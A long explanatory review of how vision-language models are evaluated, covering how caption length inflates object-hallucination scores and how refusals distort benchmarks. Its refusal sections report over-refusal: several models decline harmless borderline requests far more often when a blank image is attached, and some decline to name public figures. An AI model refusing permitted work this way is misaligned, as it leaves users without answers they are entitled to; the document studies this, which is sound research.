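Papers usually call these CHAIR_I (for "instance") and CHAIR_S (for "sentence", because the original captions were single sentences). One caption described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the caption's three objects is wrong, so it scores 33% per object and 100% per description.

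The per-description score rises with length even if the model is equally reliable throughout. If each object has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a description with n objects contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the result is 14% for 3 objects and 46% for 12. Per-object CHAIR would be 5% in both cases, so if it rises with length, there must be another cause. The model's later claims may be less reliable, or long descriptions may mention more minor objects that the annotations lack. Rohrbach and colleagues found that people often leave objects out of their captions, and that checking against only one of the two sources inflated hallucination rates.

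Shortening captions can lower per-description CHAIR much more than per-object CHAIR. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) compares how probable each sentence of a finished caption is with the image and with a blank input. It then cuts the caption at the first sentence, after the opening one, for which the image makes too little difference. On LLaVA-1.5, per-description CHAIR halved, from 21.9% to 10.9%, but per-object CHAIR fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%. Most of the apparent improvement in the per-description score therefore probably came from shortening the captions.

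### Twelve models and twenty-five instructions

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of description length and hallucination, *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*. They gave 12 models 25 different instructions to describe 256 photographs from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday scenes. For each model and instruction, they calculated the average description length and both CHAIR scores. They fitted a straight line through each model's 25 points.

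The correlation between length and per-object CHAIR ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across the models, and for per-description CHAIR it was at least 0.91. Each extra word added between 0.05 and 0.20 percentage points to per-object CHAIR, so 50 more words added roughly 2 to 10 points.

Giving every model the same instruction doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the models can still write descriptions of very different lengths. With one instruction, descriptions averaged 11 words from one model and 97 from another. Small changes in wording also affected length. One model averaged 20 words with one instruction and 101 with another.

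Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, through length. Their data fit this conclusion but can't establish it, because the study did not vary length independently of the instruction. Asking for detail lengthens the response, but it also directs the model to smaller and less certain things.

### A ranking that reverses with length

The fitted lines have different slopes, so the ranking of two models can depend on how much they write. For a description of x words, per-object CHAIR in percent is 0.174x + 0.453 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 0.054x + 6.135 for LLaVA. The lines cross where

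0.174x + 0.453 = 0.054x + 6.135, so x = 5.682 / 0.120 ≈ 47 words

mPLUG-Owl2 hallucinates less than LLaVA below 47 words and more above that length. The table gives both CHAIR scores at four lengths, which Wei and colleagues calculated from the lines.

| Length | mPLUG-Owl2, per object | LLaVA, per object | mPLUG-Owl2, per description | LLaVA, per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 14.5% |
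| 40 words | 7.4% | 8.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 60 words | 10.9% | 9.4% | 35.1% | 26.1% |
| 80 words | 14.3% | 10.5% | 48.6% | 32.0% |

At 40 words the two scores rank the models differently, because the per-description lines have already crossed at about 37 words. The crossing point also depends on the pictures. On NoCaps, which includes objects outside COCO's categories, the per-object lines cross at about 75 words.

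Other models also changed rank. On COCO, InstructBLIP had the lowest per-object CHAIR of the twelve models at 20 words but the sixth lowest at 80. In a similar reversal for video, *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports that its model hallucinated less than a rival, DiaDem, when both wrote short or medium-length captions, but more among the longest captions.

### Comparing models at equal length

Wei and colleagues turned the fitted line into a score called LeHaCE. For a chosen length ℓ, it is

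LeHaCE(ℓ) = α + βℓ

where ordinary least squares gives α and β from the model's average length and CHAIR score under each instruction. An evaluator picks one length and compares all the models there. The slope β is a second result, which shows how fast a model's errors increase as it writes more.

To test stability, the group drew three non-overlapping sets of instructions and measured how much a model's score varied between them, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. With five instructions per set, this ratio for Qwen-VL's per-object score was 0.22 with plain averaging and 0.08 with LeHaCE. With only three instructions per set, the line could be unreliable, and LeHaCE raised LLaMA-Adapter-v2's ratio from 0.27 to 0.75. The method therefore needs at least four or five instructions, which multiplies the computation the evaluation requires.

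It can also produce scores for lengths that a model never wrote. The model Lynx averaged at least 35 words under every instruction, yet the published results include a score for it at 20 words. That score depends entirely on the line staying straight outside the measured range.

Truncating every description at the same number of words or tokens takes less work, since it needs only one instruction. But the opening of a long description is not the same as the short description the model would have written, and Wei and colleagues avoided truncation because users see complete descriptions. The limit must also be low enough to shorten some descriptions. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) caps captions at 512 tokens to control for length. In Wei's study, the longest average for any model and instruction was 135 words, so a cap that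 high would have shortened few descriptions, if any.

Yes-or-no polling, as in POPE, removes length as a factor by asking about one named object at a time. It measures whether a model recognizes an object when asked about it, which can differ from whether the model mentions it unprompted. Wei and colleagues prefer to score the model's descriptions because that is closer to how people use these models.

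None of these methods fully deals with omissions. A model can lower both CHAIR scores by mentioning only what is obvious, so some evaluators also measure how much of the picture a description includes. One common choice is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are really in the picture, with recall, the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) uses F1 to make comparisons fairer. On Qwen2-VL, its method lowered per-description CHAIR from 30.0% to 21.0% at an equal F1 score, which is better evidence of fewer hallucinations than a lower CHAIR alone.

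However, a combined score can hide whether a model is stronger on recall or precision. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B with its own, more concise model of the same size. Qwen was 13.1 points ahead on a caption test that measures recall and 10.2 points behind on one that measures precision. Averaging the two results would make the models look about equally good at captioning.

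### Length itself or the accumulating context

Per-object CHAIR does not automatically rise as captions get longer, so researchers have looked for a reason why later claims are less reliable. One proposal is that attention to the image falls as the model's own words take up more of the sequence. *IKOD* (2025) examined eight models and found that hallucinated objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, and that attention to the image was lower when the model mentioned hallucinated objects. But the difference in attention ranged from 0.1% to 9.7%, so it was practically zero in at least one model.

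A second explanation is that one error leads to others. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also finds more hallucinated objects towards the end of captions, and proposes that stopping the first hallucination could prevent later ones. Since a model conditions each new token on everything it has written, an invented dog in one sentence could lead to an invented leash in the next.

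Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that the underlying cause is not length itself but the need to continue a coherent and complete description after the model has run out of things it can recognize. They tested this on three older models with 500 COCO photographs. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, and adding more description made them appear earlier still.

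Cropping is the more convincing test. It leaves less to describe, as their account requires, but adds no text, so crowding out can't explain the result. However, they measured position as a fraction of the response's length, and an earlier average position doesn't show that the total number of errors went up. The experiment with added description is harder to interpret because it both uses up content and lengthens the text before the answer.

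Each model also received five different prompts for the same picture. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in a single response, and the rest appeared in two or more. This repetition suggests that particular pictures lead a model to expect particular objects. If errors came mainly from random slips that accumulate as the text grows, they should differ more between responses.

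This account contradicts Wei's measurements less than it seems to. A longer description is more likely to exhaust what the model can recognize, so length would still predict errors without directly causing them. The account also implies that a safe length depends on the picture. Eighty words may be too many for a photograph of a cat on a plain carpet but not for one of a crowded market. LeHaCE doesn't allow for this because it compares models at one length for all pictures.

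### Where newer models make their errors

Recent studies find a less regular pattern than a steady rise. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 93,000 sentences from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Errors were least frequent in the first sentence, most frequent in the second to fourth, and less frequent again after the sixth. The group suggests this is because first sentences give an overview, late ones are often closing remarks, and the details come in between.

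*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) split each caption from six models into quarters and also found the most errors in the middle. For three of the six, including Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5, the last quarter had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the first, and the endings were often too generic to be wrong.

For LLaVA-1.5, this seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that hallucinated objects became much more frequent later in the response. The two studies use different measures, which may explain some of the difference. If the last sentences of a caption name few objects, they can contain few errors even when those objects are often wrong. Dividing errors by the number of claims, rather than the number of sentences, is therefore a better way to test whether reliability declines.

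Automated checkers can introduce their own bias. Saito and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Llama 4 one sentence at a time, without saying where it appeared in the caption, and asked them to rate its correctness from 0 to 100. Both models gave higher scores to sentences from near the beginning, whether or not they were correct. Opening sentences tend to be generic, and the group suspects that models favour them because such sentences are common in training data. An evaluator who uses a checker with this bias will miss more early errors and may wrongly conclude that errors become more frequent later in the caption. The group's own counts by position came from human annotators, so this bias doesn't affect them.

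Model rankings also depend on how evaluators check the captions. DatologyAI measured the precision of 14 models' captions both by word overlap with reference captions and by asking a language model to judge each claim. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.018. Word overlap penalizes correct details that the references omit, and long captions contain more such details.

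*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest commercial models. It asked 13 models to describe 346 images in detail. A text-only language model then read each description and answered an average of 74 multiple-choice questions about the image. It could also reply that the description didn't contain the answer. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Questions the judge could answer | Correct among those |
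|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59.4% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% |

Gemini's descriptions were more than three times as long as GPT-4o's and answered twice as many questions, and their accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. This suggests that individual claims in current models' long descriptions need not be much less reliable than those in short ones. But the comparison is between different models, each at one length, so it is weak evidence of what happens when one model writes more. The questions are also about things in the picture, so they could miss an object that a description invented.

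Even strong models still produce descriptions that contain errors. The annotators of HalDec-Bench found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, and its descriptions averaged 4.5 sentences. If the errors were independent, about 26% of the descriptions would contain at least one. At nine sentences, the figure would be 45% with the same error rate per sentence. It is still unclear whether current models also show the per-object slope that Wei and colleagues measured in 2024. None of the newer studies gave one current model many instructions and fitted a line, and their results by position suggest that errors peak in the middle of a caption instead of rising steadily.

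### Length and specificity

Longer descriptions do not necessarily contain more information. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated length from information by rewriting human captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. GPT-4o-mini wrote a verbose version of each caption, which added words but no content, and a composite version, which combined details from five people's captions. They then used CLIP to rank all 5,000 photographs by how well they matched each text. If a text is specific, its own photograph should rank near the top.

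The right photograph had an average rank of 12.2 for the composite captions, 26.8 for the originals and 34.2 for the verbose ones. Thirty participants also preferred composite captions to verbose ones of the same length. This difference would not have shown up in a test that treats length as a sign of detail.

The group also compared ways of asking GPT-4o-mini for a shorter description. "Be as concise as possible" improved the average rank by about two places compared with no length instruction. After adjusting for length, "Do not exceed 200 characters" gave a rank about ten places worse than the concise instruction. The group suggests that a hard limit makes the model cut details arbitrarily, while asking for concision lets it keep those that distinguish the picture.

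These results come from one model, and the small gain from concision is uncertain. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so the group had to exclude longer descriptions, which probably affected the condition without a length instruction most. The measure is also a poor test for hallucination. Changing one detail in 37 correct captions worsened their average rank from 17 to 31, but a wrong caption could still rank above many correct but vague ones.

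Extra length can also lower precision without adding useful content. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) shows an image for which three systems' captions supported correct answers to the same 20 of 23 questions. The shortest caption, at 123 words, had a measured precision of 100%, compared with 90.9% for an ordinary VLM's caption. The third system's caption speculated about what a wooden box was for. This example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it shows that such padding occurs but not how often.

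### When the prompt demands one word

An instruction to answer in one word prevents elaboration, but it can also prevent the model from working out the answer. A model that writes out its steps can use each one to compute the next. For a question such as how many more red cars than blue cars a picture shows, it could count each colour before subtracting. With a one-word limit, it has to do this without writing down either count.

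DatologyAI's comparison gives indirect evidence that the requested length matters for some tasks. Qwen3.5-2B, which writes out its reasoning, averaged 169 tokens per response, while the company's concise model of about the same size averaged 42. Qwen was at least two points more accurate in four of eight groups of tasks. Its largest lead was 17.1 points, in mathematics.

The advantage mostly disappeared in the larger versions. At about 4 billion parameters, Qwen averaged 1,284 tokens and the concise model 33, but Qwen led by two points or more only in reading text and documents. The concise model led by that much in four groups. Its lead was largest on tasks that require pointing to or locating objects, reaching 24.6 points on one pointing test. Long reasoning can evidently also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Even so, in every group Qwen correctly answered more than a quarter of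 the questions the concise model got wrong, so some individual questions may still benefit from reasoning.

These comparisons involve models with different training, so they don't show what happens when an evaluator tells a model that would otherwise reason to answer in one word. DatologyAI also sells the kind of data curation that made its model concise. The company expects that turning off Qwen's reasoning would lower accuracy on tasks that depend on it, but it did not test this.

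Reasoning may not help on every test. Li and colleagues found no gain on ScienceQA when Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote out its steps. To measure how much an instruction to answer in one word lowers accuracy, an evaluator would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without it, and report multi-step questions separately from simple recognition. The effect may be smaller for models that reason in hidden tokens before replying, because the instruction restricts only the visible answer. This assumes that the token limit leaves room for both the reasoning and the answer.

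## What makes a model refuse a question about an image

A model refuses when it declines to answer on grounds of policy or safety, and abstains when it declines because the evidence is missing or it is unsure. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training can also make them refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. In a benchmark, an over-refusal can look like a failure to understand the image.

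A model can refuse because of the text of the request, the content of the image, the combination of the two, or the mere presence of an image. Researchers tell these causes apart by changing one and holding the others fixed.

### Changing the text and the image separately

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models on every combination of three kinds of request and eight image conditions. The requests were direct harmful requests, unrelated harmless questions, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives the average refusal rate over the ten models for some of the combinations, with the lowest and highest rates.

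| Request | Image | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 92.6% | 79.2% / 99.6% |
| Harmful | Blank | 92.5% | 71.8% / 98.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful picture | 90.9% | 67.8% / 99.5% |
| Unrelated and harmless | None | 2.6% | 0.9% / 6.1% |
| Unrelated and harmless | Harmful picture | 18.0% | 3.5% / 41.6% |
| Unrelated and harmless | Harmful text as an image | 29.2% | 10.6% / 59.9% |
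| "List steps" | Harmful picture | 65.3% | 10.4% / 93.4% |
| "List steps" | Harmful text as an image | 87.5% | 61.7% / 100% |

The text affected refusals more than the image did. Without an image, models refused harmful requests 90 percentage points more often than harmless questions. Adding a harmful image to a harmless question raised the refusal rate by only 15 points. But the group chose 472 harmful intents that models usually refuse as text, so most refusal rates for these requests were already near 100% and an image could hardly raise them. The result therefore provides little evidence about borderline requests.

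The averages also hide opposite effects. A harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 90.7% to 76.9%, while even a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85.6% to 95.6%.

The text of a prompt can also make a model decline a harmless question about a harmless image. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three open models on ordinary questions, with and without an instruction to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 56% of POPE questions with the instruction and none without it, while LLaVA-1.6 declined only 4% with it. (The paper prints these values as percentages, such as 0.56%, but that would be 11.2 of its 2,000 questions, so they must be proportions.) The paper calls the instruction a safety constraint, but the instruction concerns whether the model has enough evidence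 to answer, so most of the resulting responses are better described as abstentions.

Gupta and Chakraborty also corrupted the images and found that the score of the response's first token still depended on the image when the model abstained. They conclude that the model retains the visual evidence and withholds the answer. However, that token is the start of the abstention, so its score's dependence on the image doesn't show that the model had the right answer. They also included questions that the model had answered wrongly without the instruction, so some abstentions may have replaced wrong answers.

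### Harmless requests with sensitive images

If a user asks for a description of an image that contains something dangerous, the model can carry out the harmless part of the request and warn about the rest without passing on dangerous details, instead of refusing or describing everything. This is called safe completion, an idea that Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, took from OpenAI's work on safety training.

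Eighteen models received the prompt "Describe the image." Each image contained a written instruction, which was harmful in 1,200 images and rewritten to be harmless in another 1,200. The harmful instructions covered 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Refusal rate, harmless text | Refusal rate, harmful text | Safe completion, harmful text |
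|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of safe completion among the 18 models, at 12.9%. The request was the same throughout, so the difference between the two refusal columns comes from the text in the image.

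The last two columns overlap, because a response that describes the image but withholds the harmful text can count as both a refusal and a safe completion. The paper's human baseline scored 100% on both. Most of GPT-5 Nano's refusals may therefore be the kind of response the benchmark is designed to reward, but most of GPT-4.1's can't be, because it almost never produced a safe completion.

It is also debatable whether the remaining responses are failures. GPT-5 answered directly in 97.2% of cases, usually by describing an image of a harmful instruction without adding a warning. Ren and colleagues argue that transcribing such text spreads it, though they accept that this is less risky than carrying out the instruction. However, a content moderator might need that transcription.

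Some refusals had little to do with how dangerous the text was. Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time on harmless text, mainly because it confused the writing in the image with the user's request. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful text from 70% to 82%, although the text remained readable.

DUAL-Bench contains no sensitive photographs, so its results may not apply to them. Li and colleagues tested ten models with harmless questions unrelated to the image. Eight refused more often when the image contained harmful text than when it was a harmful picture. The researchers suggest that models read the text and then treat it much like text in the prompt.

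### Combinations and requests to identify people

A harmful picture affects refusals much more when the model is asked to act on it. When such a picture came with an instruction to list the steps of an activity, which names nothing harmful, the refusal rate was 65.3%. With an unrelated question, it was 18.0%.

The question "Who is this?" and a portrait may each be harmless, but together they ask a model to link a face to a name, which it may refuse to do. In 2025, OpenAI's usage policies included the rule "Don't compromise the privacy of others", and Anthropic's had a similar rule about privacy and identity. These rules apply to users and don't settle whether a model may name a public figure.

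In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 declined to name Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 campaign, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the scene without naming him. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL all named him. One photograph can't establish a refusal rate, but a benchmark that scored these responses for recognition would also measure developers' policies on naming people.

Some benchmarks also define when a model should refuse. In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (2024), models were supposed to refuse personal questions about private individuals but answer those about celebrities cautiously.

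A refusal to identify someone can also look like an abstention. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalized assistants, reports that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person was in an image, even after being given a labelled reference picture. GPT-4o's explanation for this response cited safety constraints. This explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its developer's policy.

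### The same blank image with every request

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an image unrelated to a request can trigger refusals. They sent each request once as text alone and once with the same blank white image attached. The text was complete without the image, and the image could not add information about any request.

They used three sets of 100 harmless requests. Neutral requests were ordinary instructions. Borderline requests, from the over-refusal test OR-Bench, only seemed dangerous. Topic-matched requests covered the same subjects as a set of harmful ones. GPT-5 mini judged which responses were refusals. The table shows refusal rates for four hosted models, which run on their providers' servers. Each cell gives the rate without an image, then with the blank image.

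| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 2% | 12% / 63% | 3% / 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% / 2% | 12% / 46% | 4% / 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% / 14% | 11% / 34% | 11% / 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% / 2% | 16% / 13% | 11% / 18% |

On borderline requests, the first three models refused far more often with the image (p ≤ 0.0000015 for each). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect. Refusal rates on neutral requests barely changed on three of the four models, so the image lowered the level of apparent risk at which those models refused, rather than making them more cautious about everything.

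The borderline requests came from the top of a file sorted by topic, so they covered only deception and harassment. The group repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of OR-Bench's ten topics. The increases were slightly larger, at 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Flash-Lite. Refusals rose for every topic on every model, but the most affected topic differed between models. Claude's refusals rose most on deception, from 6.7% to 86.7%.

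### Other images and an instruction to ignore them

To check whether blank images were a special case, Zhang and colleagues also attached a line drawing of a rabbit. In another condition, they attached a blank image and added a system message telling the model that it was a placeholder to ignore. All the figures below are refusal rates on borderline requests.

| Model | No image | Line drawing | Blank image | Blank image and instruction to ignore it |
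|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 44% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 63% | 34% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 25% | 14% | 47% |

When the message told the three affected models to ignore the image, about three quarters of the effect remained. The blank image alone had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but adding the instruction produced one. Gemini's increase with the line drawing was not statistically significant in a second run.

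The image's colour, size and content also affected refusals, but the effects differed between models. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Compared with a blank image of the same shape, a picture of a caption about a mountain landscape raised the rate by 30 points on Flash-Lite and 28 points on Claude. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, colour made little difference, but enlarging the blank square from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side added 16 points. GPT-4o mini's rate stayed within 8 points across all the colours, sizes and contents tested. The group found the effect of content again when it tried three drawings and three captions, but the colour result for Flash-Lite comes from one pair of files.

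### Mentioning an attachment and adding text

The group next tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without any image. It refused 14% of borderline requests with no system message and 24% when a system message told it to respond to the text of the request. Adding to the message that any attached file was a placeholder with no information raised the rate to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" barely changed the rate (39%). The paper attributes the increase to asserting that an attachment exists. However, the wording "any file attached" is not quite an assertion, and the shorter message, which mentioned no attachment, had already raised the rate by 10 points.

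On Qwen3-VL-8B, attaching an image increased refusals more than mentioning one did. Mentioning an image raised the refusal rate from 51% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Attaching one as well raised it to 79%. The model refused 20 requests that it had answered when an image was only mentioned, and no requests changed in the other direction.

Prompt length doesn't explain the effect on this model. The longest filler text left the refusal rate unchanged, while a blank image with almost the same number of tokens changed it. Shorter filler texts of 63 and 273 tokens gave refusal rates of 47% and 50%, compared with 73% and 76% for blank images of similar token counts.

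### Open models without a provider's filter

Hosted services may screen requests before or after the model handles them, so a provider's filter could have caused the extra refusals. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran open models on their own servers without any filter. The blank image still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests from 51% to 83%, and by 28 and 29 points in two repetitions, so the effect does not require a filter.

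Other open models showed little or no change. Refusals went from 48% to 55% on InternVL3-8B, stayed at 37% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and went from 4% to 3% on Pixtral-12B, with no statistically significant change on any of them. Refusals on Gemma-3-12B rose from 4% to 13%, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma's results on a commercial host and on the group's own server differed by at most 3 points in any condition. Because the effect on Gemma is so small, this comparison is weak evidence about how much filters contribute to refusals on Claude or GPT-4o mini.

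The results for Qwen3-VL-8B also help to reconcile this study with the factorial test. On the clearly harmful requests that Li and colleagues used, a blank image raised that model's refusal rate only from 97.0% to 98.5%. The text can mostly determine whether a model refuses such requests, while the presence of an image still matters a great deal on borderline ones.

### Fewer harmful answers, at a cost

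The blank image also made some models safer. On 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, harmful answers fell from 18 to 0 for Claude, from 11 to 5 for Flash-Lite and from 6 to 1 for GPT-4o mini, although the last difference could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 14 to 13. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2 harmful requests without the image and 1 with it, so its extra refusals could prevent almost no harmful answers. For two other open models, an image made harmful answers more common.

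Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal, and on the share π of requests that are harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate the break-even ratio as

k = [(1 − π) / π] × (increase in false refusals / decrease in harmful answers)

The image raises Claude's rate of false refusals by 51 points and lowers its rate of harmful answers by 18 points. If 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer would have to be more than about 280 times as bad as a false refusal (k = 99 × 51/18) for the image's effect to do more good than harm.

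This calculation treats all harmless requests as borderline. Claude's refusals of neutral requests did not rise, so if only one harmless request in twenty is borderline, the ratio falls to about 14. The group doesn't claim that the effect is harmful overall, and its data can't show whether it is without information about what users ask.

### Whether attachments signal risk

The extra refusals could be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests, since an attachment would then be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues say they can't test this because they don't have data on real traffic. But they argue that a sensible rule about attachments should treat all uninformative images alike. The effect instead varied with colour, size and content, mostly persisted when models were told to ignore the image, and reversed on some models.

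The benign explanation fits some models better than others. GPT-4o mini responded almost equally to every image, as it predicts. Extra caution about images containing text could also come from training models to watch for harmful text in images. It is much harder to see why a black square would be a greater safety risk than a white one. Even so, a model could have learned an imprecise response from a real pattern in its training data, so the experiment shows that the response is unreliable, but not that it has no basis.

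Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the opposite effect in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image*. They also added a blank white image to OR-Bench requests, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 51.75% to 12.14% on InternVL2.5-4B and from 80.05% to 69.45% on Qwen2-VL-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B, refusals rose from 72% to 80%, though not significantly. The two groups used different selections of requests. They also counted refusals differently: Xia and colleagues searched for set phrases, while Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

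Measurements inside models also conflict on whether images make refusals more or less likely. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that adding an image shifts a model's activations towards those of safe inputs, which should make refusals less likely. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found a shift towards refusal. It defined a refusal direction as the difference between the average hidden states for text requests that a model refused and those it accepted. On Gemma 3 4B, both safe and unsafe images aligned strongly with this direction.

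Such a shift could explain why a blank image triggers refusals, but the shift alone doesn't predict which models will refuse more. Of the three models that D'Incà and colleagues compared, Gemma 3 showed the problem most strongly, yet in the blank-image experiment a larger Gemma 3 model changed far less than Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Comparing prompts with and without images

Evaluators often compare a model's accuracy on text alone with its accuracy on text plus an image, to see how well it uses the image. If the image also changes how readily the model refuses, the comparison reflects that change too. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it doesn't refuse, with or without an image, and refuses 12% of text-only questions and 63% of those with an image, which were Claude's refusal rates on borderline requests. If refusals count as wrong, adding an image lowers its accuracy from about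 70% to 30%, only because it refuses more often.

The distortion should be much smaller on test sets about neutral subjects such as cats or football matches, since refusal rates for neutral requests barely changed on most models. The risk is greater for questions about medicine, crime or private life, where a harmless question may seem dangerous.

When the text contains everything needed to answer, an evaluator can test the same question with no image, a blank image and the real image. The difference in refusal rate between no image and the blank image estimates the effect of attaching an image, and the difference between the blank image and the real one estimates the effect of its content. The blank image should have the same dimensions as the real one, because size affects refusals on some models. The method doesn't work for a question such as "What is the cat doing?", because the model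 should abstain when the image is blank.

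## How refusals enter the score

A refusal contains no answer to mark, but the scoring software still has to record a result. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations count a refusal as a wrong answer. Others leave refusals out, and one study of hateful memes counted each refusal as a verdict of "hateful". The same responses can therefore produce very different scores.

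### Five kinds of non-answer

| Kind | What happened | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declined on grounds of policy or safety | "I can't assist with that request" |
| Abstention | The model declined because the evidence is missing or it is unsure | "The name on the badge is not readable" |
| Provider block | The provider's filter stopped the request or withheld the response | A stop signal marked "refusal", often with no text |
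| Unreadable answer | The model answered in a form the parser doesn't accept | "(a)" where the parser expects "a" |
| Technical error | The call failed or the response ran out of tokens | An error message or an empty string |

Empty responses are the hardest to classify. A provider's filter can produce one, but so can a token limit, as Frontera Del Valle found. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026), an audit of six VLMs, counted blank responses as refusals. About 8% of Qwen2-VL's responses to questions about people were blank. The researchers ran that model on their own hardware, so a provider's filter didn't cause the blanks, but this doesn't show that the model declined to answer.

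### How evaluators detect refusals

Commercial interfaces return each response with a stop reason, which records why the output ended. Okonkwo and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the stop reason indicated a refusal or the text matched a list of refusal phrases. The stop reason was important for identifying refusals by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Of its 305 refusals on one text test, 266 had no text. The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, so they could have been miscounted as answers if the phrase list had been the only check.

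These refusals look like provider blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when a safeguard stops Fable 5, but in this study the interface listed Fable 5 as the source of all 1,945 refusals. The researchers treat the source field as a useful but imperfect signal, and they could not tell from outside which safeguard was responsible.

Searching responses for a list of refusal phrases can miss refusals because of a single character. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which used only text prompts, searched for phrases such as "I can't". The original pattern used a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals written with a curly one, all in response to prompts about North Koreans. With that pattern, the model appeared to refuse those prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the corrected ratio was 1.76.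 Phrase lists can also count answers as refusals. In another set of responses, 4 of the 67 matches were real answers that happened to contain a refusal phrase.

A language model acting as judge can recognize refusals in any wording, but it makes errors. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to decide whether VLMs had refused, abstained or corrected a false assumption when they should have. The judge's decisions about whole questions matched people's 94.0% of the time. An error rate of 6% matters little for a model that refuses half of its questions, but for a model that refuses 2%, the errors could outnumber the real refusals. Plain refusals may be easier to judge than the cases in this paper.

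### When declining is correct

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test called Ghost-100 from generated images that lack the detail the prompt asks about, such as the name on a badge with illegible text. They showed three open models 600 images with five prompts each, ranging from a yes-or-no question about whether the detail was visible to a command that forbade refusal. Human annotators accepted a response if it refused, said the detail was missing or expressed appropriate uncertainty, and they counted any specific answer as a hallucination. A scoring rule that treats every non-answer as wrong would give zero to a model that never hallucinated on this test.

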